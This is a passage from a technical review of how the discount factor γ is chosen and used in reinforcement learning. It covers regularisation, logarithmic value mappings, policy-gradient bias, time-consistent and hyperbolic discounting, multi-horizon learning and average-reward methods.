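The penalty on V(s)² applies each time the agent updates a state's value, so it affects frequently visited states more and unvisited states not at all. A designer would want the opposite, because estimates based on few visits are the least reliable.

In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) studied agents that plan with estimated transition probabilities. They showed that lowering the discount factor from γ to γₚ gives the same best policy as keeping γ and blending every estimate with one fixed distribution over next states. The fixed distribution gets a weight of (γ−γₚ)/γ, which is 9% when γ is 0.99 and γₚ is 0.9.

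Suppose the agent has tried one action 10 times and another 1,000 times. The 9% weight amounts to adding 1 imaginary observation to the first action's record and 100 to the second's. Adding 10 imaginary observations to both records would instead give the fixed distribution a weight of 50% for the first action and 1% for the second.

Rathnam and colleagues compared lowering γ with adding the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action. They used three small tasks, with 5,000 datasets for each, in which the number of observations varied only moderately across states and actions. Adding imaginary observations led to significantly better policies on two of the tasks and similar ones on the third. Those two tasks included the random ten-state task that Jiang and colleagues had originally used to demonstrate the benefit of a shorter horizon.

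They also derived a formula that sets the weight separately for each state and action. Without any tuning, it performed close to or better than the best single weight, including in a simulation of chemotherapy decisions. However, a version for agents that learn action values without a transition model did worse than a single fixed weight. The evidence for this remedy therefore comes mainly from small problems where the agent can estimate a model.

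These findings matter outside simulations because, as Rathnam and colleagues note, applications in mobile health, medicine and education often use a low or zero discount factor when data are scarce. Records of human decisions rarely cover the options evenly. If clinicians nearly always chose the same treatment, lowering γ would regularise the estimates for that treatment more than those for the rare alternatives.

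### Action gaps and the logarithmic mapping

The studies above explain why a low γ can help, but low values often fail completely, even when the agent has plenty of data. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) investigated this with a chain of 50 states. Reaching the left end earns a reward of 1, reaching the right end earns −1, and every move has a 25% chance of going the wrong way, according to Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors*. Always choosing left is the best policy at any γ.

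The researchers removed exploration from the experiment by updating every state and action in turn. An agent that stored a separate value for each state learned the best policy at every γ. When the agent instead used features that each covered several neighbouring states, performance fell sharply once γ dropped below a threshold, and wider features raised that threshold. These features could still represent the correct values exactly, so the failure came from the learning process.

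Experiments by van Seijen and colleagues suggest that small action gaps don't explain why a low γ can hurt learning, though this is a common explanation. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. The researchers multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, but performance hardly changed. They then added 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again saw little difference.

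They proposed instead that the trouble arises because the size of the gap varies greatly between states. In a version of the chain where moves never fail and only the left end gives a reward, the gap d steps from the reward is γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1). The gap 1 step away is 1.6 times the gap 49 steps away when γ is 0.99, 157 times when γ is 0.9 and about 280 trillion times when γ is 0.5. Training typically minimises the average squared error over all states, and an error that is negligible near the reward can be large enough to make the agent choose the wrong move far from it.

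Taking logarithms removes this difference. In the same chain, the gap between the logarithms of the two action values is −2 ln γ in every state, whatever its distance from the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore trained the value function on

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

where x is an ordinary value. The γᵏ term keeps the logarithm finite when x is zero, and means that the agent can distinguish values down to roughly that of a reward of 1 arriving k steps later. The constants c and d only scale and shift the result.

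The mapping needs two more changes to work on general tasks. Averaging the logarithms of different values gives a lower result than taking the logarithm of their average, so random outcomes would make the estimates too low. The algorithm corrects this by doing part of the averaging on the ordinary values, before taking logarithms. Negative values have no logarithm, so the algorithm learns separate value functions for positive and negative rewards and subtracts the second from the first.

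With these changes, the agent solved the chain at every γ tested. This is good evidence for the explanation because the mapping equalises the gaps without changing the best policy. Van Seijen and colleagues then added the mapping to DQN and tuned γ on six Atari games. The best value was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN, and the new version performed strongly across 55 games. But values such as 0.5 gave no further improvement. They suspected that DQN's other settings no longer suited such a low γ, and that unidentified causes also contributed to the strong results at 0.96. The method makes γ easier to choose but adds three settings, k, c and a second step size.

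This account is compatible with the case for regularisation. A lower γ reduces errors caused by scarce data, but the problem in the chain experiment came from sharing features between states, even with plenty of data. An agent that uses a neural network to learn a long task from little data faces both problems, and the best γ depends on which is worse.

### The factor missing from actor-critic code

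Most actor-critic programs don't optimise the discounted return in the first place. The actor's correct update for the discounted return is a sum over the steps of an episode:

Σ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

π(aₜ|sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes that action more likely. The action value Q already discounts the rewards that follow step t. The extra γᵗ discounts the whole decision because the decision comes t steps after the start. Common implementations keep the discounting inside Q but leave out γᵗ.

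They do so because, with γ at 0.99, a decision at step 500 would get a weight of 0.007, and the agent would learn almost nothing about how to act late in an episode. Tang and colleagues give the usual justification, that such weights put much too little emphasis on later steps for a designer who cares about the undiscounted score.

Philip Thomas pointed out the mismatch in 2014 but left open whether the shortened update maximises some other objective. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that in general it does not. If an update follows the slope of some function, then for any two parameters, changing the first must affect the update to the second exactly as changing the second affects the update to the first. They constructed a two-step task in which these effects differ for every γ below 1.

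Nota and Thomas also found a task where the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions and has to use the same probability of choosing action A for both. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 followed by 100, and B gives 2 followed by −100. Always choosing A gives a total reward of 99, and always choosing B gives −99. With γ at 0, the agent ignores the final reward, so A looks better by 2 in the first state and B looks better by 4 in the second. The shortened update adds these differences together, so the agent learns to always choose B, which is the worst policy on both the discounted and the undiscounted return. The correct update would give the second decision a weight of zero and lead to A. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and note that longer tasks can produce the same failure with γ at 0.99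 or higher.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library and found that all eight omit γᵗ, but only one of the original papers acknowledges this. The proof doesn't apply directly to every complete algorithm, because some reuse old data or modify the update in other ways. Nota and Thomas also accept that these methods work well in practice, and call the reason an open question.

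Part of the answer may be that the shortened update is close to the correct one for the undiscounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the difference between them is at most proportional to 1−γ. The shortened update leaves out the effect of a policy change on which states the agent visits later, and this effect matters less as γ approaches 1. But noise and value errors are also largest when γ is close to 1.

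Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with the critic's discount factor set to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. They tuned the step size for each configuration and averaged 30 runs. The best undiscounted score always came from a factor below 1, and using 1 usually lowered performance.

Lower noise explained only some of the advantage of discount factors below 1. When Zhang and colleagues replaced complete returns with less noisy bootstrapped targets, scores at γ = 1 improved in four of the six tasks, but factors below 1 were still better. They then averaged the critic's targets over extra transitions from the same states, which should reduce noise further. This did little harm at γ = 0.99 but significantly lowered performance in four tasks at γ = 1. They concluded that a critic with a longer horizon generalises less well to states it has not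 trained on.

They also restored the missing γᵗ and judged both versions by the discounted return, the objective for which the restored update is correct. The usual update, which omits γᵗ, still did better in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. To find out why, the researchers reversed the sign of all rewards after the point in each episode where γᵗ fell below 0.05. The update with γᵗ then did much better in 10 of the 12. Omitting γᵗ seems to help when late experience resembles early experience, because the agent can learn from all of it, but it does harm when the two conflict.

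### Changing γ during training

If a low γ makes learning easier and a high γ fits the task better, a designer can start low and finish high. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps, they reduced 1−γ by 2%, which lengthened the effective horizon by about 2%. The schedule reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, having started near 0.95. In some runs they also began with a higher learning rate, which is the step size for the network's parameters, and lowered it as γ rose. The table gives average scores after 20 and 50 million steps:

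| Game | Fixed γ, 20M | Rising γ, 20M | Fixed γ, 50M | Rising γ, 50M | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |

Raising γ during training mainly made learning faster. On Q*bert, the score was 64% higher than with a fixed γ after 20 million steps, but only 8% higher after 50 million. The Seaquest average at 20 million steps is misleading, because two of the five runs scored above 11,000 and the other three scored lower than every run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low γ reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck with a mediocre policy. They got one such run to improve again by increasing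 its random exploration.

The largest gains came when the researchers also lowered the learning rate during training, but they didn't test a falling learning rate with a fixed γ, so the results don't show how much the rising γ contributed. When they let γ keep rising past 0.99, the value estimates became far too high and scores dropped sharply. A designer who uses a schedule still has to choose where γ starts, how fast it rises and where it stops, along with the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Such schedules date back at least to 1997, and OpenAI used one in 2018 for its Dota 2 agents.

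Tang and colleagues propose keeping γ low and adding a series of corrections to recover the value under a higher factor γ′. The agent can estimate each correction from values under γ. Each one multiplies the upper bound on the remaining error by (γ′−γ)/(1−γ). With γ at 0.99 and γ′ at 0.999, this ratio is 0.9, so it takes 22 corrections to reduce the bound to a tenth. Each correction also adds sampling noise, and in a small test the total error fell at first and then rose slightly as more were added. A few corrections improved established algorithms, but the designer has to choose how many to use.

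Meta-gradient methods adjust γ automatically throughout training. In each round, the agent updates its policy using the current γ. It then evaluates the new policy on fresh experience and calculates how a slightly different γ in the update would have changed the result. It moves γ in the direction that would have improved that result. Amit and colleagues report that Xu, van Hasselt and Silver achieved significant gains this way in 2018.

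The measurement on fresh experience is itself a return and needs its own fixed discount factor. A low factor makes the method favour short-sighted policies, while a factor close to 1 makes the measurement noisy. The designer also has to choose a step size for the changes to γ.

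## Keeping discounting consistent over time and across tasks

An agent should not abandon a plan merely because time has passed, and a given γ should ideally have the same effect in every task. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, keeps plans stable over time. But the same γ can have different effects in different tasks, because a step may last a fraction of a second or a whole day, and an episode may last 25 steps or 4,000.

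### How a plan can reverse itself

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now or 15 two steps later, and it divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. The 15 is worth 15/3, or 5, so the agent takes the 10. Ten steps earlier, the 10 was worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 15 was worth 15/13, or 1.15, so the agent planned to wait. It would have given up an immediate reward of 0.24 to remove the option of taking the 10. Its preference changed when the 10 was three steps away and both rewards were worth 2.5.

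With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values is 1.5γ² at every distance, so an agent with γ above 0.816 always prefers the 15 and one with a lower γ always prefers the 10. Researchers call this time consistency, which means that a plan that is best now is still best later if nothing unexpected happens.

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward that arrives after a delay t by 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365.

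Such preferences can be reasonable when the risk of losing the reward is unknown. A known, constant chance of stopping leads to exponential discounting, but Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about that chance can lead to hyperbolic discounting. If every continuation probability γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average chance of lasting t steps is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t)

This does not justify the reversal, however. An agent that has survived ten steps has evidence that its environment is fairly safe. Its chance of lasting another two steps is 1/13 divided by 1/11, or 0.85, so the 15 is worth 12.7 and the agent should still wait for it. The reversal happens only if the agent treats every step as its first and ignores the evidence from having survived.

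### Strotz's result and agents that age

If the discount depends only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Robert Strotz proved this in 1955, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) derives it again for agents that act in discrete steps. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. The choice between a reward at delay t and another at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). As time passes, both delays shrink, so if the ratio differs between any two delays, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. The ratio therefore has to be constant, and that constant is γ.

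Lattimore and Hutter also let the discount depend on the agent's age. At each age, the agent has a list of weights, one for every future date. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in all environments exactly when its lists at different ages are proportional over the dates that remain. An agent can therefore use almost any weights, as long as it attaches them to fixed dates. For example, an agent that counts every reward in full up to step 1,000 and ignores everything afterwards is consistent, but an agent that always counts the next 1,000 steps is not, because the end of its window keeps moving.

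In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. An agent with a moving window that covers only the current step and the next always sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step, because waiting longer would lower the discounted value.

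Programs that plan a fixed number of moves ahead use this kind of moving window. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs are seldom seriously inconsistent in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the example. They also prove a limit on the loss, which depends on how much the weights change from one age to the next. Rounding errors in γ and cutting off an exponential discount after a long enough window therefore do little harm.

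Larger changes in γ can reverse an agent's preferences. An agent whose γ rose from 0.8 to 0.9 while in use would at first prefer the reward of 10 to the reward of 15 two steps later, but would choose the 15 when the choice arrived. The training schedules in the previous section avoid this problem as long as γ stops changing before the agent is put to use.

An agent that knows its discount weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy from which no single later self would gain by deviating. In the example with growing rewards, the agent with a two-step window has exactly two such policies. It can be ready to collect on every odd step, which gives 1/2, or on every even step, which gives 2/3. Both are better than waiting forever, but the theory gives no general way to choose between such policies, even though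 their values can differ. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

### Discount factors that vary with the state

Time consistency alone does not require the same discount factor in every state. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what kind of discounting follows from basic requirements on rational preferences. The agent compares prospects, each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Its preferences have to satisfy seven axioms:

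| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | An agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. |
| Negative transitivity | An agent that does not prefer A to B, or B to C, does not prefer A to C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery over A and C is better than B and another is worse. |
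| Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | Two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there. |
| Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks its later policies in the same order just before and just after it takes an action. |
| Horizon continuity | Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility towards that of never switching. |

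The first four axioms come from standard decision theory and imply that the agent maximises an expected utility U. Pitis also assumes that preferences depend on the current state and not on the date or the history. A designer can meet this condition by adding the relevant history to the state.

From these requirements, Pitis derives a more general Bellman equation:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′)]

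Each state and action can have its own discount factor, Γ, because one value may not be enough. Suppose there are two paths, and on each, leaving now is worth 80 and leaving one step later is worth 70. If staying on the first path forever is worth 0, the equation requires Γ to be 70/80, or 0.875. If staying on the second forever is worth 50, it requires Γ to be (70 − 50)/(80 − 50), or about 0.667. A task that contains both paths needs both discount factors.

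Pitis gives an example with three parallel paths along a cliff, where the agent can jump down to a lower path but never climb up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Pitis also assigns plausible values to several routes that jump down at different times. No fixed γ below 1 reproduces all these values if each path is a single state. With γ at 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path worth −20, reversing their order.

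Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever could make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that many steps can't be repeated. A chess player can't keep moving the same pawn to the same square, so the player needs no preference about a game that repeats that move forever.

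For any fixed γ below 1, Pitis can still construct a reward function that gives the same best policy and optimal values as the original preferences. But the reward for an action equals its optimal utility minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state, so the designer would already need to know the optimal utilities. The constructed reward can also rank suboptimal policies wrongly, as in the cliff example, which matters because an agent in training is usually choosing between such policies.

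Pitis's equation also covers hyperbolic discounting in which time is always counted from the first step. If the state includes the step number t, the discount factor is (1+t)/(2+t), which rises from 0.5 at step 0 to 0.92 at step 10. The axioms allow this pattern and many others, but they don't determine which one a designer should use.

### Testing a time-consistent agent

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes an agent that learns several value functions at once, each with its own γ, and acts on a weighted average of them that approximates the hyperbolic value. The agent always measures delay from the current step and keeps the same weights, so it can reverse its earlier plans.

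In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) built a version that keeps to the objective it had at the start of the episode. At step t, it multiplies each value function's weight by its γᵗ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. By step 10, γᵗ is 0.001 for a γ of 0.5 and 0.90 for a γ of 0.99, so the agent relies more and more on the value functions with longer horizons.

They trained this agent on 50 Atari games, with ten discount factors and three runs per game, and compared it with four others:

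| Compared with | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent that restarts the clock | 39 | 18% |
| The same agent with the step number as an input | 33 | 8% |
| Agent that learns ten γs but acts on the largest | 36 | 17% |
| Agent with a single γ of 0.99 | 40 | 51% |

The second comparison is the most informative because both agents know the step number and differ only in whether their weights change. Its smaller improvement suggests that part of the gain in the first comparison came from knowing the step number, which the two exponential agents in the last two rows were not given.

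Moghimi and colleagues also score the agents on total clipped game reward, whereas the hyperbolic agents aim to maximise a discounted sum. The time-consistent agent becomes more far-sighted as an episode goes on, which may raise its total score even if consistency itself has no benefit. Far-sightedness probably doesn't explain the whole result, since acting on the largest γ throughout did worse in 36 games. The results favour adjusting the weights during an episode over restarting the discounting at each step, but they don't separate the benefit of consistency from the benefit of becoming more far-sighted.

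### The same γ in short and long tasks

A γ of 0.99 keeps 78% of the value of a reward 25 steps away, but only 0.004% of the value of one 1,000 steps away. To keep 78% at 1,000 steps, γ would have to be about 0.99975. An agent that uses a γ of 0.99 for both a 25-step task and a 1,000-step task therefore gives substantial weight to a reward at the end of the short task but almost none to one at the end of the long task, even though its time preferences are consistent within each.

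The difference also affects learning, because the gap in value between good and bad moves shrinks with distance from the goal, as in the 50-state chain in the previous section. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal and γ is 0.99, moving one step closer raises the value by 0.79 from 25 steps away, but by only 0.00004 from 1,000 steps away.

Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of γ on 13 maze tasks. Their agent, GITA, learns from recorded movements to reach any goal that the user specifies. It controls a simulated point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid. Some datasets contain long journeys through the maze, while others contain short fragments that the agent has to combine. The table shows the success rates on five of the tasks, averaged over eight runs:

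| Task | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long journeys | 91.0% | 89.0% | 0.7% |
| Ant, giant maze, fragments | 41.5% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Point, large maze, fragments | 72.7% | 61.5% | 20.6% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long journeys | 54.1% | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, fragments | 10.0% | 61.2% | 67.5% |

The best single value for all 13 tasks was 0.99, with an average success rate of 67.8%. Choosing the best of the three values for each task raised the average to 74.3%. This gap of 6.5 percentage points is the kind of sensitivity that Adkins and colleagues proposed to measure, but differences on individual tasks can be much larger. On the ant task with fragments in the giant maze, the success rate was 25 points lower with 0.99 than with 0.98.

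The humanoid generally did better with a higher γ than the ant, which fits its longer episodes of up to 2,000 or 4,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the ant. But discounting may not be the only cause, because γ also sets the average length of the jumps through recorded data that GITA learns from. At 0.995, the average jump is 200 steps, the full length of a recorded fragment in the ant and point mazes, so many jumps are cut short by the end of the fragment. Dutenhefner and colleagues warn that this change in the training distribution may explain part of the drop at high γ.

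### A shorter time step needs a higher γ

Even within one task, the meaning of γ depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second with γ at 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or five seconds. If the designer doubles the decision rate without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to two and a half seconds. A reward ten seconds away is now 400 steps away instead of 200, and its weight falls from 13% to 1.8%.

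To keep the same weight at the same time in seconds, the designer has to adjust γ:

new γ = old γ^(new step length / old step length)

Halving the time step means taking the square root of the discount factor, which turns 0.99 into about 0.995. Making the step ten times shorter turns 0.99 into about 0.999. With this correction, the agent in the earlier example would still have waited for its larger reward when its controller ran ten times as fast.

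Rewards may need rescaling too. Doubling the number of steps doubles how often the agent receives a per-step reward, but it still receives a one-off reward for success only once. With γ at 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100. At the corrected γ of about 0.995, the total is nearly 200. Unless the designer also halves the per-step reward, its weight relative to the reward for success roughly doubles.

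Moghimi and colleagues changed the number of steps in a task without changing the discount parameter, k. Their simulated investor can buy one goal halfway through a fixed period or save for another, twice as valuable, at the end. They divided the period into either 10 or 30 steps and adjusted the investment returns to match. With hyperbolic discounting and k at 0.05, going from 10 to 30 steps raised the chance of buying the early goal from 28% to 44% and lowered the chance of reaching the later one from 74% to 59%. Without discounting, the chance of buying the early goal hardly changed, from 24% to 23%. Dividing k by three in the 30-step version would have kept the discount the same over the investment period.

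The correction does not make learning equally easy. A higher γ lets errors in the value estimates build up further (see the previous section). Each action also lasts half as long, so a single choice usually makes less difference to the return. Pitis also notes that values are sensitive to γ when it is near 1. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%.

Published values of γ are hard to compare for the same reason. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, so a γ of 0.99 per decision is about 0.9975 per frame. An agent that used a γ of 0.99 but chose a new action every frame would have a horizon a quarter as long in game time.

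### Setting γ from the length of an episode

Some designers choose γ by task length. Dutenhefner and colleagues report that the standard implementation of HIQL, the method they built GITA on, uses 0.995 for the longest mazes and 0.99 for everything else.

TD-MPC2 is an agent that Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023 to learn many control tasks with the same settings. It calculates γ from the episode length T by setting the effective horizon to T/5, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. Episodes of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps therefore get discount factors of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995. In all three cases, a reward on the last step has between 0.6% and 0.7% of its full weight at the start of the episode, so discounting is about equally strong relative to episode length. Beyond 1,000 steps, the horizon stays at 200 and the weight falls quickly, to about two billionths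 in a 4,000-step episode.

The length of an episode is only a rough guide to how far ahead an agent needs to look. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents to collect 40 items on a 25-by-25 grid within 5,000 steps. They placed the items in two clusters and varied how spread out each cluster was. The best γ was 0.938 for the tighter clusters and 0.969 for the looser ones, which correspond to horizons of 16 and 32 steps. Higher values of γ also tended to work better when there were fewer items.

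TD-MPC2's rule would give a horizon of 200 steps in all these cases because they have the same time limit. The comparison is imperfect, since Samiei and colleagues used a much simpler algorithm that stores a separate value for every state and action. But it shows that the distance between rewards can matter more than the time limit, and a designer may not know that distance before training.

### Learning several horizons at once

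Instead of choosing one γ, an agent can learn values for several. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, use this idea to make a single long horizon easier to learn. They learn a value function for a short horizon, then learn only the difference that each longer horizon adds. If W is the difference between the values under γ₂ and a smaller γ₁, it satisfies its own Bellman equation:

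W(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′)]

V₁ is the value under γ₁, and it serves as the reward. With a reward of 1 at every step and horizons of 25, 50 and 100 steps, the first value is 25 and the two differences are 25 and 50. These three numbers add up to 100, the ordinary value for γ = 0.99.

The short-horizon part can settle quickly, and the longer parts can build on it. Each part can also have its own step size and its own number of observed rewards before it bootstraps. Romoff and colleagues prove that for linear value functions with matching settings, the method gives the same result as ordinary learning, so any advantage comes from treating the horizons differently. They also report gains on Atari games with frequent rewards, using a default sequence in which each horizon is double the previous one. The designer still has to choose the longest horizon, which is the one the agent acts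 on.

The hyperbolic agent uses one neural network to learn complete value functions for different γs, with a separate output for each. It scored higher than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned the same value functions and acted on only one of them did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra predictions, which help the network learn useful features, and not from hyperbolic discounting.

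A smaller experiment in the same study shows that hyperbolic discounting replaces the choice of γ with a choice of k. The agent chose between paths with different rewards and lengths, under an unknown risk of dying at each step. When k matched the true distribution of risks, the mean squared error of the agent's value estimates was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ tested. Doubling k raised the error to 0.493, and quadrupling k raised it to 1.281. When the risks followed a different distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly more accurate than the best single γ, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266.

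GITA mixes horizons by using jumps of different lengths. It discounts a jump of k steps as if it were one step, so a goal 1,000 steps away is 100 jumps away when k is 10. Longer jumps make progress towards distant goals easier to detect but make nearby states harder to tell apart. Dutenhefner and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the best jump length is roughly −d ln γ for a goal d steps away, or about 10 when d is 1,000 and γ is 0.99. GITA therefore learns values for many jump lengths and trains one policy on five of them, with the most influence going to the lengths at which progress is clearest.

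Across 23 tasks, GITA's success rate averaged 7 percentage points higher than OTA's. OTA is an earlier method that uses one jump length, chosen separately for each task. GITA used the same five jump lengths on every task, but Dutenhefner and colleagues tuned γ for each task instead. On the 13 maze tasks, GITA averaged 73% and OTA 66%. With γ fixed at 0.99, GITA averaged 68% at the end of training, so most of its advantage on the mazes seems to depend on tuning γ.

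Samiei and colleagues try to remove that choice as well. Their agent learns ten sets of action values, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity, and a small network called a mixer assigns a weight to each set in each state. The mixer adjusts these weights to reduce the Bellman error of the combined values, calculated with γ = 1. Meta-gradient tuning adjusts a single γ, whereas the mixer lets the agent use different horizons in different states.

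They tested it on three gridworld tasks in sequence: collecting items, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a large reward before it disappears and then collecting smaller ones. The best single horizons were 16 to 32 steps for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and 128 for the third. In all ten runs, the agent adapted to each change and scored between 36 and 40 points, close to what the best single horizon scored on each task. In the third task, it always learned to reach the large reward but collected the smaller ones less reliably.

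The mixer sometimes favoured discount factors that performed worse on their own, as it did in five runs on the third task. Samiei and colleagues suggest that randomness in training caused similar failures in the second task. The mixer's objective may also contribute, because it favours values that predict one another well, and these may not lead to the highest score.

Samiei and colleagues still had to choose the ten discount factors and a different initial learning rate for each task (0.001, 0.1 and 0.01). They also reset the learning rate and the amount of exploration whenever the task changed, so the agent did not have to detect the change. The experiment supports automatic selection of γ in small gridworlds, but it does not yet show a method that works across tasks without tuning.

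Mixing horizons can also bring back the preference reversals that exponential discounting avoids. Suppose an agent averages values computed with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and again chooses between 10 now and 15 two steps later. The 15 is worth 9.2, so the agent takes the 10. From ten steps earlier, the 10 is worth 4.5 and the 15 is worth 6.6, so it prefers to wait. The method of Romoff and colleagues avoids this because its parts add up to the value under a single γ. Moghimi and colleagues avoid it by changing the weights with the step number. Reversals can still occur in a mixer whose weights depend only on the state.

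## Training without a discount factor

The methods described so far still need at least one γ. A designer can avoid γ by training for the average reward per step, or by training a sequence model to choose actions that fit a requested return. Both approaches add new settings, and performance can be sensitive to those too.

### Average reward and differential values

The average reward of a policy π is its reward per step over the long run:

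r(π) = lim (1/n) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], as n grows without limit

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states. Moving from A to B earns a reward of 3, and moving from B to C or from C back to A earns nothing, so the average reward per step is 1.

The average is 1 wherever the agent starts, so it can't show which state is better to be in. For that, the agent learns differential values, which add up how far future rewards lie above or below the average. Starting from A, these differences are 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 and so on, and their running total repeats the pattern 2, 1, 0. The differential value of A is the mean of that pattern, which is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. The Bellman equation loses its γ and gains a subtraction:

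v(s) = E[r − r(π) + v(s′)]

An agent that does not know r(π) keeps an estimate of it, R̄, and updates both estimates after each move:

δ = r − R̄ + V(s′) − V(s)
V(s) ← V(s) + αδ
R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

If α is 0.5, η is 0.1 and all estimates start at zero, the first move from A to B gives a δ of 3. This raises V(A) to 1.5 and R̄ to 0.15. Anton Schwartz published the first algorithm of this general kind, R-learning, in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that subtracting the average reward keeps the values from growing without bound.

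### The case for average reward in continuing tasks

Sridhar Mahadevan reviewed variants of R-learning in 1996, but discounting remained the standard choice. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues argued that discounting is a mistake in continuing tasks such as routing internet packets or managing a warehouse's stock.

The argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, a policy at least as good as every other in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so it can't represent every policy. Suppose an agent must use the same action in two states. Action X is worth 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, while Y is worth 1 and 2. Neither action is better in both states, so the designer has to decide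 how much each state counts.

Weighting the states by how often the policy visits them in the long run seems natural for a task that never ends. But γ then has no effect on which policy is best, because of this identity:

Σ d(s) v(s) = r(π) / (1−γ)

Here d(s) is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state s, and v(s) is the state's ordinary discounted value. If the first state is drawn from d, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is r(π) at every step. The expected discounted sum is then r(π) × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals r(π)/(1−γ). In the three-state loop with γ at 0.8, the discounted values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. The average reward is 1, so their mean is 1/(1−0.8) = 5.

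Common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising this weighted average, so γ still affects what they do. In an example from the same paper, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes return to the start after five steps. Going right has the higher average reward, 0.4 per step compared with 0.2, and by the identity it also has the higher weighted average of discounted values at any γ. But when γ is 0.5, the discounted value at the start is 1.03 for going left and 0.13 for going right, so the agent goes left. It goes right only when γ exceeds 0.84.

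A designer could instead weight each state by how likely the agent is to start there. That gives a well-defined discounted objective, and it makes sense when episodes keep returning to the start. Naik and colleagues object that in a continuing task, the agent may never see its starting states again. Their claim that discounting is "not an optimization problem" therefore applies only to its usual definition in continuing tasks.

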